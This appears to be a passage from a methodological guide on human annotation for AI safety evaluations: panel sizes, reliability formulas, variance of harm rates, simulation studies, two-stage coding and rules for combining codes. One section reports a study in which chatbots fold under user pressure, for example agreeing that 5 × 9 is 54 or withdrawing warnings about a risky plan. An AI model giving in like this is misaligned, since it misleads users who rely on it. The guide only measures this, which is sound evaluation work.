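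Most suites contain both clear and ambiguous items, so average agreement overstates how well small panels perform. Suppose a coder gives the majority code 98% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 60% of the time on the rest. The average is 90%, but three coders would recover the majority code on only 93% of the items, compared with 97% if agreement were 90% on every item. Five coders would raise this only to 94%, because nearly all the remaining errors are on the ambiguous items.

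Closely divided items can be common. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, collected 40 ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations. On about a quarter of the conversations, 15 to 25 raters voted "safe" and 15 to 25 voted "unsafe". Three raters drawn from a 25–15 split would be unanimous 28% of the time, and the evaluators would then not see the disagreement. Two separate panels of three would reach different majority labels about 43% of the time.

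Coders also make some of the same errors, which weakens a majority vote. Three people trained by the same supervisor may share a habit that the rest of the pool doesn't have. Suppose each coder gives the pool's majority code 90% of the time, but on half the items they all rely on the same cue and are right or wrong together, while on the other half they err independently. A majority vote of three coders then matches the pool's majority code 93.6% of the time, a vote of five matches it 94.6% of the time, and adding more coders can't raise the rate above 95%.

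If the whole pool of coders misreads a rule, the pool's majority label is wrong, and a larger panel will produce that wrong label more reliably.

### Averaged ratings

When coders rate responses on a scale, evaluators often average the ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the average will be. If one coder's ratings have reliability ρ, the average of K coders' ratings has reliability:

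K × ρ / [1 + (K − 1) × ρ]

Solving for K gives the number of coders needed to reach a target:

K = target × (1 − ρ) / [ρ × (1 − target)]

Reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes 4 × (1 − ρ) / ρ coders, where ρ is the reliability of a single rater. The three psychiatrists who rated mental-health responses had a pooled single-rater reliability of 0.269, so they would need 4 × 0.731 / 0.269 = 10.9, or 11 coders, to reach 0.80. The factor "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" had a reliability of 0.087 and would need 42 coders, or 15,120 ratings for 360 responses.

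*PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings made by language models, shows how evaluators can use the formula for planning. In an earlier collection of human drawings, one person's creativity ratings had a reliability of 0.39. The median drawing had eight ratings, which gives a predicted reliability of 0.84. *PainterBench* notes that the single-rater figure depends on the raters and the questions, so nobody knows it before collecting data. A pilot gives only a rough estimate. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling, one expert's ratings on one outcome had a reliability of 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.39. By the formula, reaching 0.80 would take 16 experts, but the number could be anywhere from 7 to 36 given that interval.

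In the counselling study, the average of 15 experts had an estimated reliability of 0.79 on this outcome, which matches the formula's prediction. This match does not independently confirm the formula, because no counselling sample had ratings from all 15 experts. On another outcome, the reliability was only 0.03 for one expert and 0.30 for the average of 15.

The formula treats each coder's departures from the group as random noise that averages out, but the psychiatrists' departures weren't random. Jafari and colleagues found consistent gaps of up to 1.69 points between raters on the five-point scales, and argue that a larger pool of annotators couldn't resolve them. Suppose half of all psychiatrists would give a response a 2 because it lacks a disclaimer, and half would give it a 4 because it recommends a doctor. The average of 42 psychiatrists would be close to 3, a score none of them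 gave, with a standard error of about 0.15 points. Another panel of 42 from the same population would probably produce nearly the same average.

The average also depends on who is in the pool. If the evaluators recruited all 42 psychiatrists from a programme that requires explicit disclaimers, the average would move towards 2. Three psychiatrists can't show how common each view is in the profession, so the figure of 42 coders is more precise than the evidence supports. For one of the eight factors, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, and the formula can't give a useful number of coders when reliability is negative.

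### A rate for a model

Errors on single items matter less when the evaluators only want to know how often a model's responses are harmful, because many of them cancel out across the suite. The uncertainty in the rate has two main sources. Another sample of prompts would contain easier or harder cases, and other coders might label the same responses differently. For independent codes:

variance of the rate = between-item variance / N + within-item variance / (N × K)

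The standard error is the square root of this variance. If both variances are 0.10 and the evaluators can afford 3,000 codes, they could choose any of these designs:

| Items | Coders per item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.2 points |
| 300 | 10 | 1.9 points |

The second term of the formula depends only on the total number of codes, so it is the same in all three designs. The first term shrinks as N grows. Therefore, if new items cost nothing, one coder per item is always the best choice for estimating a rate.

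Evaluators can estimate the within-item and between-item variances from a double-coded sample. For a yes-or-no code, the within-item variance is half the share of coder pairs that disagree. In the stalking suite, coders disagreed on 10% of items, so the within-item variance is 0.05. The two coders used "harmful" for 52 of their 400 codes, a rate of 13%, so the total variance is 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.113, which leaves 0.063 between items. The standard error of the rate is 2.1 points. Having two more people code the same 200 items would add 400 codes and reduce it to 1.9. Having two people code 200 new items would also add 400 codes, but would reduce it to 1.5.

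New items do cost something if someone has to write the prompts or run a long agent task. In that case, the best number of coders is:

K = √[(within-item variance / between-item variance) × (cost of an item / cost of a code)]

If the variances are equal and producing an item costs nine times as much as coding it, the best K is 3. Evaluators who code most items once should still double-code a random subset, since they can't measure agreement otherwise.

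The variance formula doesn't account for some coders being stricter than others on every item. If only three people code the whole suite, labeling more items doesn't reduce the effect of their strictness or leniency on the rate. Correcting this adds a third term, the variance between coders divided by the number of different coders. Suppose coders' rates of "harmful" have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the same three people code all 1,000 items, the standard error is 3.1 points instead of 1.2. If 30 people split the same 3,000 codes, it is 1.5. Five points is not an extreme assumption, since the three annotators in the study of mental-health stigma had rates from 24.7% to 66.7%.

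Evaluators can recruit many coders without collecting many codes per item. To estimate a rate, it is usually better to have 30 people code different parts of a suite than to have three people code all of it, provided the 30 get the same training.

### The spread of opinion

Some evaluators want to know what share of people would object to a response, which a small panel estimates poorly. If 30% of the pool would call a response harmful, a panel's estimate has a standard error of 26 percentage points with three coders, 14 with ten and 10 with twenty. With two categories, three coders can only be unanimous or split 2–1, so the entropy of an item's labels is either 0 or 0.92 bits.

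Studying this required datasets with far more ratings per item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presented two collections of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. DICES-990 has 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from raters in India and the United States. DICES-350, which Oesterling and colleagues used, has ratings from the same 123 Americans for every conversation. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and policy violations. The researchers collected so many ratings partly so that others could draw panels of ordinary size from the data and see how much the results vary.

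DICES-350 also shows how much one careless rater can affect a small panel. The researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. A panel of three drawn at random from the original 123 would have had a 40% chance of including at least one of those 19, and each one included would have had a third of the votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how many coders it takes to capture the spread of codes. His main data were 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 codes for whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. He trained models on the codes of 3 to 100 randomly chosen coders per item, then tested them on KL divergence and entropy correlation. KL divergence measures how far a model's predicted share for each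 code is from the coders' actual share. Entropy correlation measures whether the model is most uncertain about the items that divide coders most.

The percentages below show the share of the possible improvement from each number of coders, where 0% is a model trained only on majority labels and 100% is a model trained on labels from all available coders.

| Coders per item | Sentence pairs: KL divergence | Sentence pairs: entropy correlation | DICES-990: KL divergence | DICES-990: entropy correlation |
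|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular category, which a few coders can estimate fairly well. Ranking items by ambiguity also requires estimating the smaller shares. Ten coders may therefore be enough to match the overall shares well, but evaluators who want to find the most divisive items need 20 to 50. Kohli calls the DICES results exploratory and doesn't expect the exact thresholds to carry over to other tasks.

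Trained models can partly make up for having few codes per item by learning from similar items, so these percentages are optimistic for evaluators who use the codes directly. Kohli also measured how well the entropy of the sampled codes correlated with the entropy of all 100, and found a correlation of only 0.44 with three coders, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with twenty. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of polarisation between groups of annotators, also found little improvement beyond 20 annotators per item, although some variability remained at any number.

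### The *Forest vs Tree* simulations

Evaluators may compare two chatbots by having people code their responses to see which has the lower rate of harmful responses. They may also compare two systems that predict human codes, such as automated judges, to see which comes closer to the actual codes. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied the second kind of comparison. The title refers to the choice between many items with few codes each (the forest) and a few items with many codes each (the trees).

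No dataset has enough items and enough codes per item to test every design, so the researchers simulated the data:

1. They fitted a statistical model of human disagreement to a real dataset. The model generates a different set of category probabilities for each item. One simulated comment might get "toxic" from 10% of people and another from 55%.
2. They generated K human codes for each of N items.
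3. They generated K responses per item from system A, using the same probabilities as for the humans, and from system B, using distorted probabilities. System A was therefore better by design.
4. They scored both systems against the human codes and calculated the difference.
5. They mixed the responses of A and B together and repeated the scoring many times, to see what differences would arise by chance.
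6. They looked for the smallest budget, N × K, at which the difference between A and B was statistically significant (a p-value of 0.05 or less).

The five fitted datasets were one on toxic comments, DICES-350, D3code (offensive language judged by people in 21 countries), and one for each of two questions about job-related tweets. The analysis also included invented distributions with 2 to 12 categories.

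The comparison used four metrics. Accuracy is the share of items on which a system's most common answer matches the most common human code. Total variation and KL divergence compare the full distributions of system answers and human codes. "Wins" is the share of items on which one system is closer to the humans than the other. Each cell below gives the smallest tested budget that was sufficient, followed by the K with the lowest p-value at that budget.

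| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 120) | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 200) |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 80) | 1,000 (K = 20) | 1,000 (K = 300) |
| D3code | 2,500 (K = 2) | 1,000 (K = 140) | 2,500 (K = 60) | 1,000 (K = 100) |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 40) | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 1) |
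| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 (K = 100) | 250 (K = 240) | 500 (K = 80) | 500 (K = 500) |

For every dataset, at least one metric needed no more than 1,000 codes in total, and the smallest total almost always came with more than 10 codes per item. Accuracy, however, worked best with one or two codes per item on four of the five datasets.

A majority vote hides small errors. If system B's probabilities are slightly distorted, its most common answer out of 100 will still usually be right, so B catches up with A as the number of codes per item (K) grows. With a fixed total number of codes, raising K also reduces the number of items (N), which makes the comparison noisier. In simulations of toxic comments with 2,500 codes, the better system scored higher on accuracy in 86% of runs with 2,500 items and one code each, but in only 41% with 25 items and 100 codes each. The systems can tie, so 41%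 doesn't mean that B usually won. On total variation, the better system won in 86% of runs with one code per item and 82% with 100.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise the advice as more items for accuracy, more raters for the range of opinion, and about 1,000 codes in total. But accuracy required 2,500 codes on two of the five datasets. The budgets in the table also assume a fairly large distortion of system B, and comparing systems closer in quality would take more codes.

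A bigger problem is that some of the best designs cover very few items, as dividing the budgets by K shows. The best design for DICES with total variation has 500 codes and 80 coders per conversation, so it covers about six conversations. For question 3 about job tweets, the best design with KL divergence has 500 people coding a single tweet. So few items can be enough in the simulation because it applies the same kind of distortion to system B throughout. A real judge might work well on ordinary requests but fail on requests in Somali or requests disguised as fiction, and six conversations would probably include neither.

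The best K also depends on whether evaluators want a low p-value or a narrow confidence interval. For the narrowest interval, the best K for total variation fell to between 1 and 8 on the five datasets, and for accuracy it was 1 on all of them. A design that reliably detects a difference between two systems can therefore give a poor estimate of its size.

### Ratings on a scale

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) used a similar simulator for numerical ratings, such as toxicity on a five-point scale. It found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, detecting a significant difference in mean absolute error (the average gap between a system's mean rating and the human mean) required at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings.

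For a fixed budget, mean absolute error and a metric based on earth mover's distance benefited more from extra raters than from extra items. Earth mover's distance measures how far ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one set into another. Wins, a metric that compares two systems' errors item by item, benefited more from extra items. Homan and colleagues explain this with an example in which system A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, so A wins. If new raters change A's error to 0.11, A still wins, so the extra precision changes the average error but not the wins metric.

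The gap between 25,000 ratings and the 1,000 codes in *Forest vs Tree* comes partly from the size of the difference each study tried to detect. Homan and colleagues used a distortion of 0.05 in their main example with toxicity ratings, while the table above uses 0.3. These values aren't strictly comparable because the studies distort different kinds of data, but both found that telling similar systems apart takes more ratings.

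The advice to consider as many as 100 raters per item also goes well beyond the data. The two datasets Homan and colleagues describe in most detail have five ratings per item, too few to show how opinions on any single item are distributed. They assumed a bell-shaped distribution and counted any value beyond the end of the scale as the lowest or highest rating. They chose the distributions of item averages and spreads by looking at how well the curves matched the data.

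### When the same people code many items

Both simulators treat the codes on one item as unrelated to the codes on the next, as though every code came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real codes from DICES-350, the toxicity data and D3code instead of fitting distributions. In one version, they drew raters separately for each item. In another, they drew a set of raters and kept all of each person's codes together, so a strict rater stayed strict across items.

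Differences between systems were harder to detect when the researchers kept each rater's codes together than when they drew raters separately. On DICES, with 30% of system B's responses altered at random, detecting the difference with mean absolute error took 1,000 codes either way, but the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. With 20% altered, the required budget rose from 1,000 codes to 2,500. The difference in accuracy became significant at 25,000 codes with raters drawn separately, but not at any budget up to 50,000 with each rater's codes kept together. The toxicity raters had worked in batches of 20 comments, and taking the batches into account raised the budget for accuracy from 500 codes to 2,500.

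The researchers recommend more annotators per item, but their results on DICES don't separate the effect of more codes per item from the effect of more people in the study. When they kept each rater's codes together, the same K people coded every item, so with K = 1 the human standard was one person's opinions. Some of the benefit of a larger K therefore came from having more people in the study, which evaluators can also get by dividing the items among a larger group. A fair test would compare 100 people who each code every item with 100 people who each code a few, at the same total number of codes.

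The toxicity data have only five raters per comment, so resampling them to simulate a panel of 20 repeats the same five opinions. The researchers acknowledge that resampling is a poor substitute for collecting more ratings.

### Single ratings in translation research

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite recommendation using real ratings in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. Each language pair had 181 source documents, and three translators rated every system's version of each document. The researchers drew smaller simulated studies from these ratings and checked whether systems that differed significantly in one study ranked in the same order in another.

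Studies with one rating on each of n documents gave consistently more stable system rankings than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. The variance formula predicts this result because systems were ranked by their average scores, and an average benefits more from new items than from repeated ratings. In the English–Chinese data, averaging over all shared documents raised the average correlation between two translators' system rankings to 0.85, from 0.29 on single documents.

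The ranking of English–German systems was also roughly twice as stable when one translator rated every system's version of a document as when the versions were assigned without restriction. A strict translator then marks down all the systems together, which leaves their order unchanged. Evaluators who compare two chatbots can do the same by giving both responses to a prompt to the same coder, without revealing which model wrote which.

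Riley and colleagues studied only rankings and had at most three ratings per item, all from experts. They caution that raters may be noisier on other tasks. Even in translation, the number of ratings needed depends on their purpose. Riley and colleagues cite a 2015 study of crowd workers, which concluded that a good score for an individual segment of text required at least 15 ratings.

The four studies measured different things, so they disagree less than their recommendations suggest. The starting points below are judgements based on the studies' results and the calculations above. Results from a pilot should replace them where possible.

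| Purpose | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|
| A majority label for each item | Three coders, and more on items that split |
| One model's harmful rate | One coder for most items, two on a random subset, with the work spread over many people |
| Comparing two models' harmful rates | The same, with one coder labelling both responses to a prompt |
| Comparing two judges by accuracy against the majority | One to three coders and as many items as possible |
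| Comparing two judges by their distance from the full range of codes | At least ten coders, but still enough items to cover every type of request |
| Estimating the share of people who would object | About ten to twenty coders |
| Ranking items by how much they divide people | Twenty to fifty coders |

A pass-or-fail decision may need less data than a precise score. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a test of whether a language model can do an annotator's job, uses three annotations per item and recommends at least 100 items. Models that passed with 300 items had usually passed with about 100, although their scores kept changing as items were added.

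### Coding in two stages

Evaluators often need both item labels and a rate, and don't know in advance which items are ambiguous. They can have two people code every item, then send only the items on which those two disagree to more coders. If a third person codes each of those items, the majority labels are the same as if all three had coded everything, because a third vote can't overturn two matching codes. In the stalking suite, this would take 420 codes instead of 600.

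Sending items to three more coders when the first two disagree works better still. On items where 90% of the pool would choose the same code, the final majority is right 98.5% of the time with an average of 2.5 codes per item, compared with 97.2% for three coders on every item. On items where the pool would split 60–40, the final majority is right only 67% of the time, partly because the first two coders agree on the less popular code 16% of the time and those items are never sent to more coders.

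This selection can badly distort a rate. Suppose a suite has 800 responses that no coder would call harmful and 200 ambiguous ones that each coder has a 30% chance of calling harmful. On average, 6% of codes should then be "harmful". In the first stage, two coders would typically split on 84 of the ambiguous responses, agree on "harmful" for 18 and "not harmful" for 98. Eight more people then code the 84 split responses.

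| How the evaluators calculate the rate | Expected result |
|---|---|
| First-stage codes only | 6.0% |
| All codes from both stages, pooled | 12.0% |
| The share of "harmful" codes for each response, averaged over responses | 4.7% |

Pooling the codes doubles the rate because the ambiguous responses contribute ten codes each and the others only two. Averaging by response weights every response equally but still gives the wrong rate, because the extra codes lower the split responses from 50% "harmful" towards 30%, while the 98 responses that both coders happened to pass stay at zero. The 18 responses that both coders called harmful also keep that label, although 70% of the coder pool would reject it.

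The simplest way to calculate the rate is to use only the first-stage codes, though the second stage is still useful for improving the labels. If the evaluators also want to know how ambiguous the whole suite is, they need extra codes on some of the responses that didn't split. They could take a random 92 of those 916 responses and have eight new people code them along with the 84 split ones. They would then use the second-stage codes alone, giving each split response a weight of 1 and each sampled response that didn't split a weight of 916 / 92, or about 10.

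The expected rate is again 6%. The sample of 92 would contain about 12 ambiguous responses, which represent the 116 that the first two coders agreed on by chance. Without the sample, the evaluators would know about only 84 of the 200 ambiguous responses. The weighted rate is less precise than the first-stage rate because each sampled response counts as ten, so evaluators should use the weights mainly to study how opinion is divided.

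Kappa and other agreement figures should come from the first stage, before any items are selected for the second. The second-stage coders should be new people who receive the disputed and agreed items in one shuffled batch, without the earlier codes. A coder who knows that others disagreed about an item may look harder for a reason to call it harmful.

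## Combining codes into a reference label

After coding, evaluators have several codes for each response but usually want a single rate of harmful responses. That rate can depend heavily on how they combine the codes. Suppose three coders label the same 100 responses from an ambiguous suite.

| Coder A | Coder B | Coder C | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | 18 |
| Harmful | Harmful | Not harmful | 7 |
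| Harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful | 15 |
| Not harmful | Harmful | Not harmful | 15 |
| Not harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful | 45 |

The coders split on 37 responses. Suppose also that an adjudicator reads those 37 and rules that 11 are harmful. The evaluators could then report any of these rates:

| Rule | Calculation | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful if any coder says so | 55 of 100 responses | 55% |
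| Average share of "harmful" codes | 98 of 300 codes | 33% |
| Adjudicate the split responses | 18 + 11 of 100 responses | 29% |
| Keep only unanimous responses | 18 of 63 responses | 29% |
| Majority vote | 25 of 100 responses | 25% |
| Weight coders by estimated accuracy | 18 responses, plus 7 with a probability of 0.29 each | 20% |
| Harmful only if every coder says so | 18 of 100 responses | 18% |

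### Majority vote

Majority vote works well when coders disagree because of oversights. For *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025), three people labelled 1,000 responses to programming requests. They sometimes coded an answer with a warning as a plain answer, typically because they overlooked a short caution in a long response. If only one person misses the caution, the other two outvote them.

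A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the coders make. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), researchers read all 91 conversations on which a majority of human annotators and a majority of language models disagreed about intent. They found that the annotators had treated overlapping categories as mutually exclusive. For example, annotators would label a conversation "Financial Harm" but not "Non-Violent Crime", even when both applied.

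A 2–1 vote also doesn't show why the third coder dissented. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that the dissenter could have a different threshold for offence or could have misread the post.

Evaluators should choose the rule before they see the results, because some rules make results look better than others do. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a method for restoring safety to fine-tuned models, compared five rules for combining the votes of three automated judges. One rule gave a response the desirable label if any judge chose it. On the smallest models, this rule made the method look more successful than majority vote did. The researchers used majority vote for their main results.

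### Keeping only the unanimous items

Some evaluators drop items on which coders disagree, which is reasonable if they want a set of clear test cases. *HateCheck* (2020), a suite for testing hate-speech detectors, had five annotators label each of 3,901 short texts. On 22 texts, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. *HateCheck* removed those texts and all others built from the same templates, 173 in total, so that the suite would still cover different targets of hate evenly.

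Dropping disputed responses is harder to justify when evaluators want a rate, because the model did produce them. It can also raise or lower the rate. In the 100-response example, the rate is 29% with unanimous responses only and 25% with majority vote. In the earlier stalking suite, dropping the 20 split responses would leave 16 harmful responses out of 180, or 9%, compared with 12% after adjudication.

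Dropping items with conflicting labels makes the remaining labels look more accurate. In a human check of 450 rows from *CompOrca*, an automated judge's first pass matched human labels on 83.3% of rows. When the researchers dropped every row on which any of five passes disagreed, agreement with the human labels rose to 92.0%, but only 300 rows were left. They conclude that the repeated passes excluded unstable rows and did not improve the labels.

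Evaluators who drop items should explain why and calculate agreement with and without them. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI agents act when a task is risky, started with 251 items and three annotators per item. The researchers dropped eight items, four because the scenario had no clear user request and four because several labels were defensible. On the other 243, pairs of annotators agreed 77.1% of the time. Even if no two annotators had agreed on any of the dropped items, the figure for the full set would have been 74.6%, so the exclusions made little difference to agreement.

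### Adjudication in Parikh's study

An adjudicator can reread an item, consult the codebook and correct a mistake, even if two of three coders made it. But the reference label then depends heavily on one person's interpretation. In the 100-response example, the adjudicator decides 37 labels.

Parikh sent the same scenes to 60 models from 13 vendors. In one, the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54. In others, the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they didn't take, or encouragement to quit work and day-trade. The codes record each transcript's "trajectory" (whether the model held its position or gave in) and its "manner" (how the model did so, such as by naming the user's feelings or citing its own rules).

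Parikh built the codebook from 40 transcripts by writing 97 codes, then merging and grouping them. Six language models applied the draft to every transcript. Parikh compared their labels with his own to find ambiguous definitions, then retired one code, split another, renamed several and tightened the weakest definition. The revised version had one trajectory code and 17 manner codes, and Parikh froze it before producing any of the reported results. He tried one further revision but rightly rejected it, because it raised agreement among the language models without bringing them closer to any person's independent codes.

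On 198 transcripts that had not supplied examples for the codebook, the six language models agreed with Parikh's trajectory labels at kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. With an earlier set of rules, the same models reached only 0.68 to 0.81. All these figures use one person's labels as the reference, so they don't show how often a second person would agree with him.

Agreement on manner was much lower. Parikh and two student assistants independently coded 50 transcripts. The students had the codebook, a one-page sheet and about 45 minutes of training on a worked example. Krippendorff's alpha among the three coders was 0.46, and pairwise values ranged from 0.40 to 0.52.

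Parikh then adjudicated all three people's codes where they differed from the language models' codes. He accepted 113 marks and ruled out 73, and alpha rose to 0.79. However, he had now edited all three sets of codes by one set of rules, and he says that the 0.79 largely measures the consistency of his own rulings. If an adjudicator settled every disagreement and changed each coder's sheet to match, alpha would be 1, even if the coders rejected every ruling. The 0.79 is also partly circular, because at least three of the six language models had already proposed 112 of the 113 marks he accepted.

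The rulings may still have improved the labels. In the transcripts that Parikh breaks down by vendor, he had originally marked 3 as containing a warning from a model that held its position, while the students had marked 12 and 11. For naming the user's feelings, he had marked 9 and each student 18. After he revised his own codes, his kappa with one student rose from 0.26 to 0.80 for warnings and from 0.33 to 0.83 for naming feelings. That student had coded later and never saw the language models' marks. But Parikh had trained the student and could have passed on his revised reading of the codes. The check also covers only two codes. For another code, models citing their own rules or nature, Parikh had marked 2 transcripts, one student 6 and the other none.

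The study's results depend on these codes to different degrees. Newer models folded less often, and a model's fold rate correlated with its score on a capability index at −0.64 on the first set of scenes and −0.69 on a second. One contested rule counts a model as folding if it takes back a warning. In a scene where a nursing student plans to drop out and run an online shop, models folded in 83% of conversations, mostly by taking back their warnings. The correlation doesn't depend much on this rule, since it was −0.67 on both sets when Parikh counted only endorsements of the plan as folds in scenes of this kind.

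Parikh also found that six of the 17 manner codes differed by vendor, and four of those differed again on the second set. Anthropic's models named feelings, gave warnings and offered alternatives more often than average. Google's models cited themselves more often, but this finding relies on the code on which the three people sharply disagreed. A simple text search for self-reference showed a similar pattern, which makes the finding more credible.

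### Weighting coders by their estimated accuracy

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed a similar problem in medicine, where several doctors might record different answers from the same patient and nobody knew the true answer. Their method estimates the true answers and each doctor's error rates together.

For two categories, each coder has two rates. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that the coder labels harmful, and specificity is the share of truly harmless responses that the coder labels not harmful. Applied to the 100 responses, the method works like this:

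1. Choose provisional labels, usually by majority vote. Here 25 responses are harmful and 75 are not.
2. Estimate each coder's rates from those labels. Coder C labelled 18 of the 25 harmful, a sensitivity of 0.72, and none of the other 75, a specificity of 1. Coders A and B each labelled all 25 harmful, along with 15 of the other 75, so each has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.80.
3. Calculate the probability that each response is harmful. For the seven that only A and B labelled harmful, the weight for "harmful" is 0.25 × 1 × 1 × 0.28 = 0.07. The weight for "not harmful" is 0.75 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 1 = 0.03. The probability is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.03) = 0.70.
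4. Estimate the rates again, using these probabilities instead of the provisional labels, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The probability that each of the seven disputed responses is harmful falls from 0.70 to 0.56, then to 0.49, and finally to 0.29. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". The final specificity for A and B is 0.75, because each often labels a response harmful when neither of the others does. If 80 responses are harmless and A and B each wrongly flag a quarter of them, they will both flag about five by coincidence. The model therefore estimates that only two of the seven are harmful. Adding up the probabilities gives a harmful rate of 20%. If the evaluators instead choose the more probable label for each response, the rate is 18%.

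The model can thus overturn a majority. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives another example, in which category 1 has a prevalence of 20%. Two coders assign an item to category 1, and a third, more accurate coder assigns it to category 2. The first two coders wrongly choose category 1 for 40% and 30% of the items that belong in category 2. The model gives the item a probability of only 0.11 of belonging in category 1.

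Passonneau and Carpenter also used the model to label the meanings of words in sentences, with codes from up to 25 crowd workers per item. Most of the labels had high estimated certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the crowd data cost less than half as much as conventional annotation.

The certainty depends on the model's assumptions that each item has one true category and that, among items in the same category, coders make their errors independently. Suppose the same supervisor taught A and B to count any mention of tracking technology as harmful. Their agreement on the seven responses would then come from this shared rule, and the calculation of five coincidences would be wrong. If they also agreed on most other responses, the model would probably rate both as accurate and attribute the mistakes to C.

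Evaluators can't detect this problem from a poor fit if they have only three coders. With two categories, the model has seven unknowns: the prevalence and two rates for each coder. The counts of the eight possible voting patterns provide seven independent numbers, so the model will often fit them perfectly whether or not its assumptions are true. Evaluators need more coders, or some items with trusted labels, to test those assumptions.

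### Keeping the full distribution

Instead of choosing one label for each response, the evaluators could record the share of coders who called it harmful: all of them for 18 responses, two-thirds for 7, one-third for 30 and none for 45. These shares average 33%, which estimates how often a randomly chosen coder would call a randomly chosen response harmful, not the share of responses that are harmful.

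To count harmful responses, the evaluators still need a cut-off. With three coders, requiring at least one "harmful" code counts 55% of responses as harmful, requiring two counts 25%, and requiring three counts 18%. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the cut-off as a policy decision. An evaluator mainly worried about missing dangerous responses might choose a low one.

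A distribution can also hide the coders' uncertainty. If ten coders split 5–5 on whether a response is harmful, each may be sure of their code, or all ten may find both codes reasonable and pick one because the form requires it. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish these cases by letting coders select every option they consider reasonable.

### When the human reference changes the result

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) found that an estimate could more than double depending on whose codes they treated as correct. They studied Lita, a companion chatbot that stored notes about itself but, because of a fault, had not merged repetitive ones. They wanted to know how many of the 184 notes would have merged without the fault, so they had a language model judge whether one note made another redundant. Based on its judgments, 25.5% would have merged.

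Two members of the research team independently coded 100 pairs of notes, using the same wording as the language model. They agreed on only 58, and their kappa was 0.02. One marked 36 pairs as redundant and the other marked 24, but they had only 9 in common. Two people choosing that many pairs at random would also share about 9.

The researchers used the human codes to estimate how often the language model was wrong, and recalculated the merge rate. They did this with three different references.

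| Human reference | Pairs used | Estimated merge rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which the coders agreed | 58 | 37.5% (22.0–55.7%) |
| Coder B alone | 100 | 52.2% (39.1–60.9%) |
| Coder A alone | 100 | 63.0% (53.3–69.0%) |

The estimate from the agreed pairs is not necessarily the best, even though it is closest to the language model's own figure. Leaving out the 42 disputed pairs removed the cases that people found hardest. The share of rejected pairs that the language model should have accepted was 4.9% on the agreed pairs, compared with 13.3% using coder B's labels and 25.0% using coder A's. The 37.5% estimate assumes that the error rates on the agreed pairs also apply to the disputed ones, which seems unlikely.

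The coders used instructions written for a language model, and Ikeda and Ishikawa did not test whether clearer instructions would help, so the near-zero kappa doesn't measure how well people can do this task. A pilot would have revealed the problem before the researchers relied on the codes.

Coders who agree closely may still share errors, which an outside expert can look for. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five language models apply a 72-code codebook to messages from teachers using an AI platform. An education researcher with teaching experience then made 855 comparisons between two sets of codes for the same message, without knowing who or what had produced either set.

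The expert had a clear preference in 515 comparisons between a person's codes and a language model's, choosing the person's 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet on a scale where 1 means identical sets of codes, the average overlap was 0.52 between two people and only 0.30 between a person and a model. Anyone who treated the human codes as correct would have concluded that the models coded worse.

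The expert also thought that people applied some codes too rarely. The expert endorsed the code for English language skills 61% of the time when only the language model had applied it, but 30% of the time when only the person had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human consensus contained a shared bias. The evidence for this is weaker than for the overall result. All three people had coded only about 285 of the 2,560 messages, so in most cases the expert was probably rejecting one person's code rather than a consensus. The expert also chose between whole sets of codes, so it is hard to tell what the expert thought of any one code. Liu and colleagues used only one expert, and they acknowledge that another might have preferred the human coders' interpretation.

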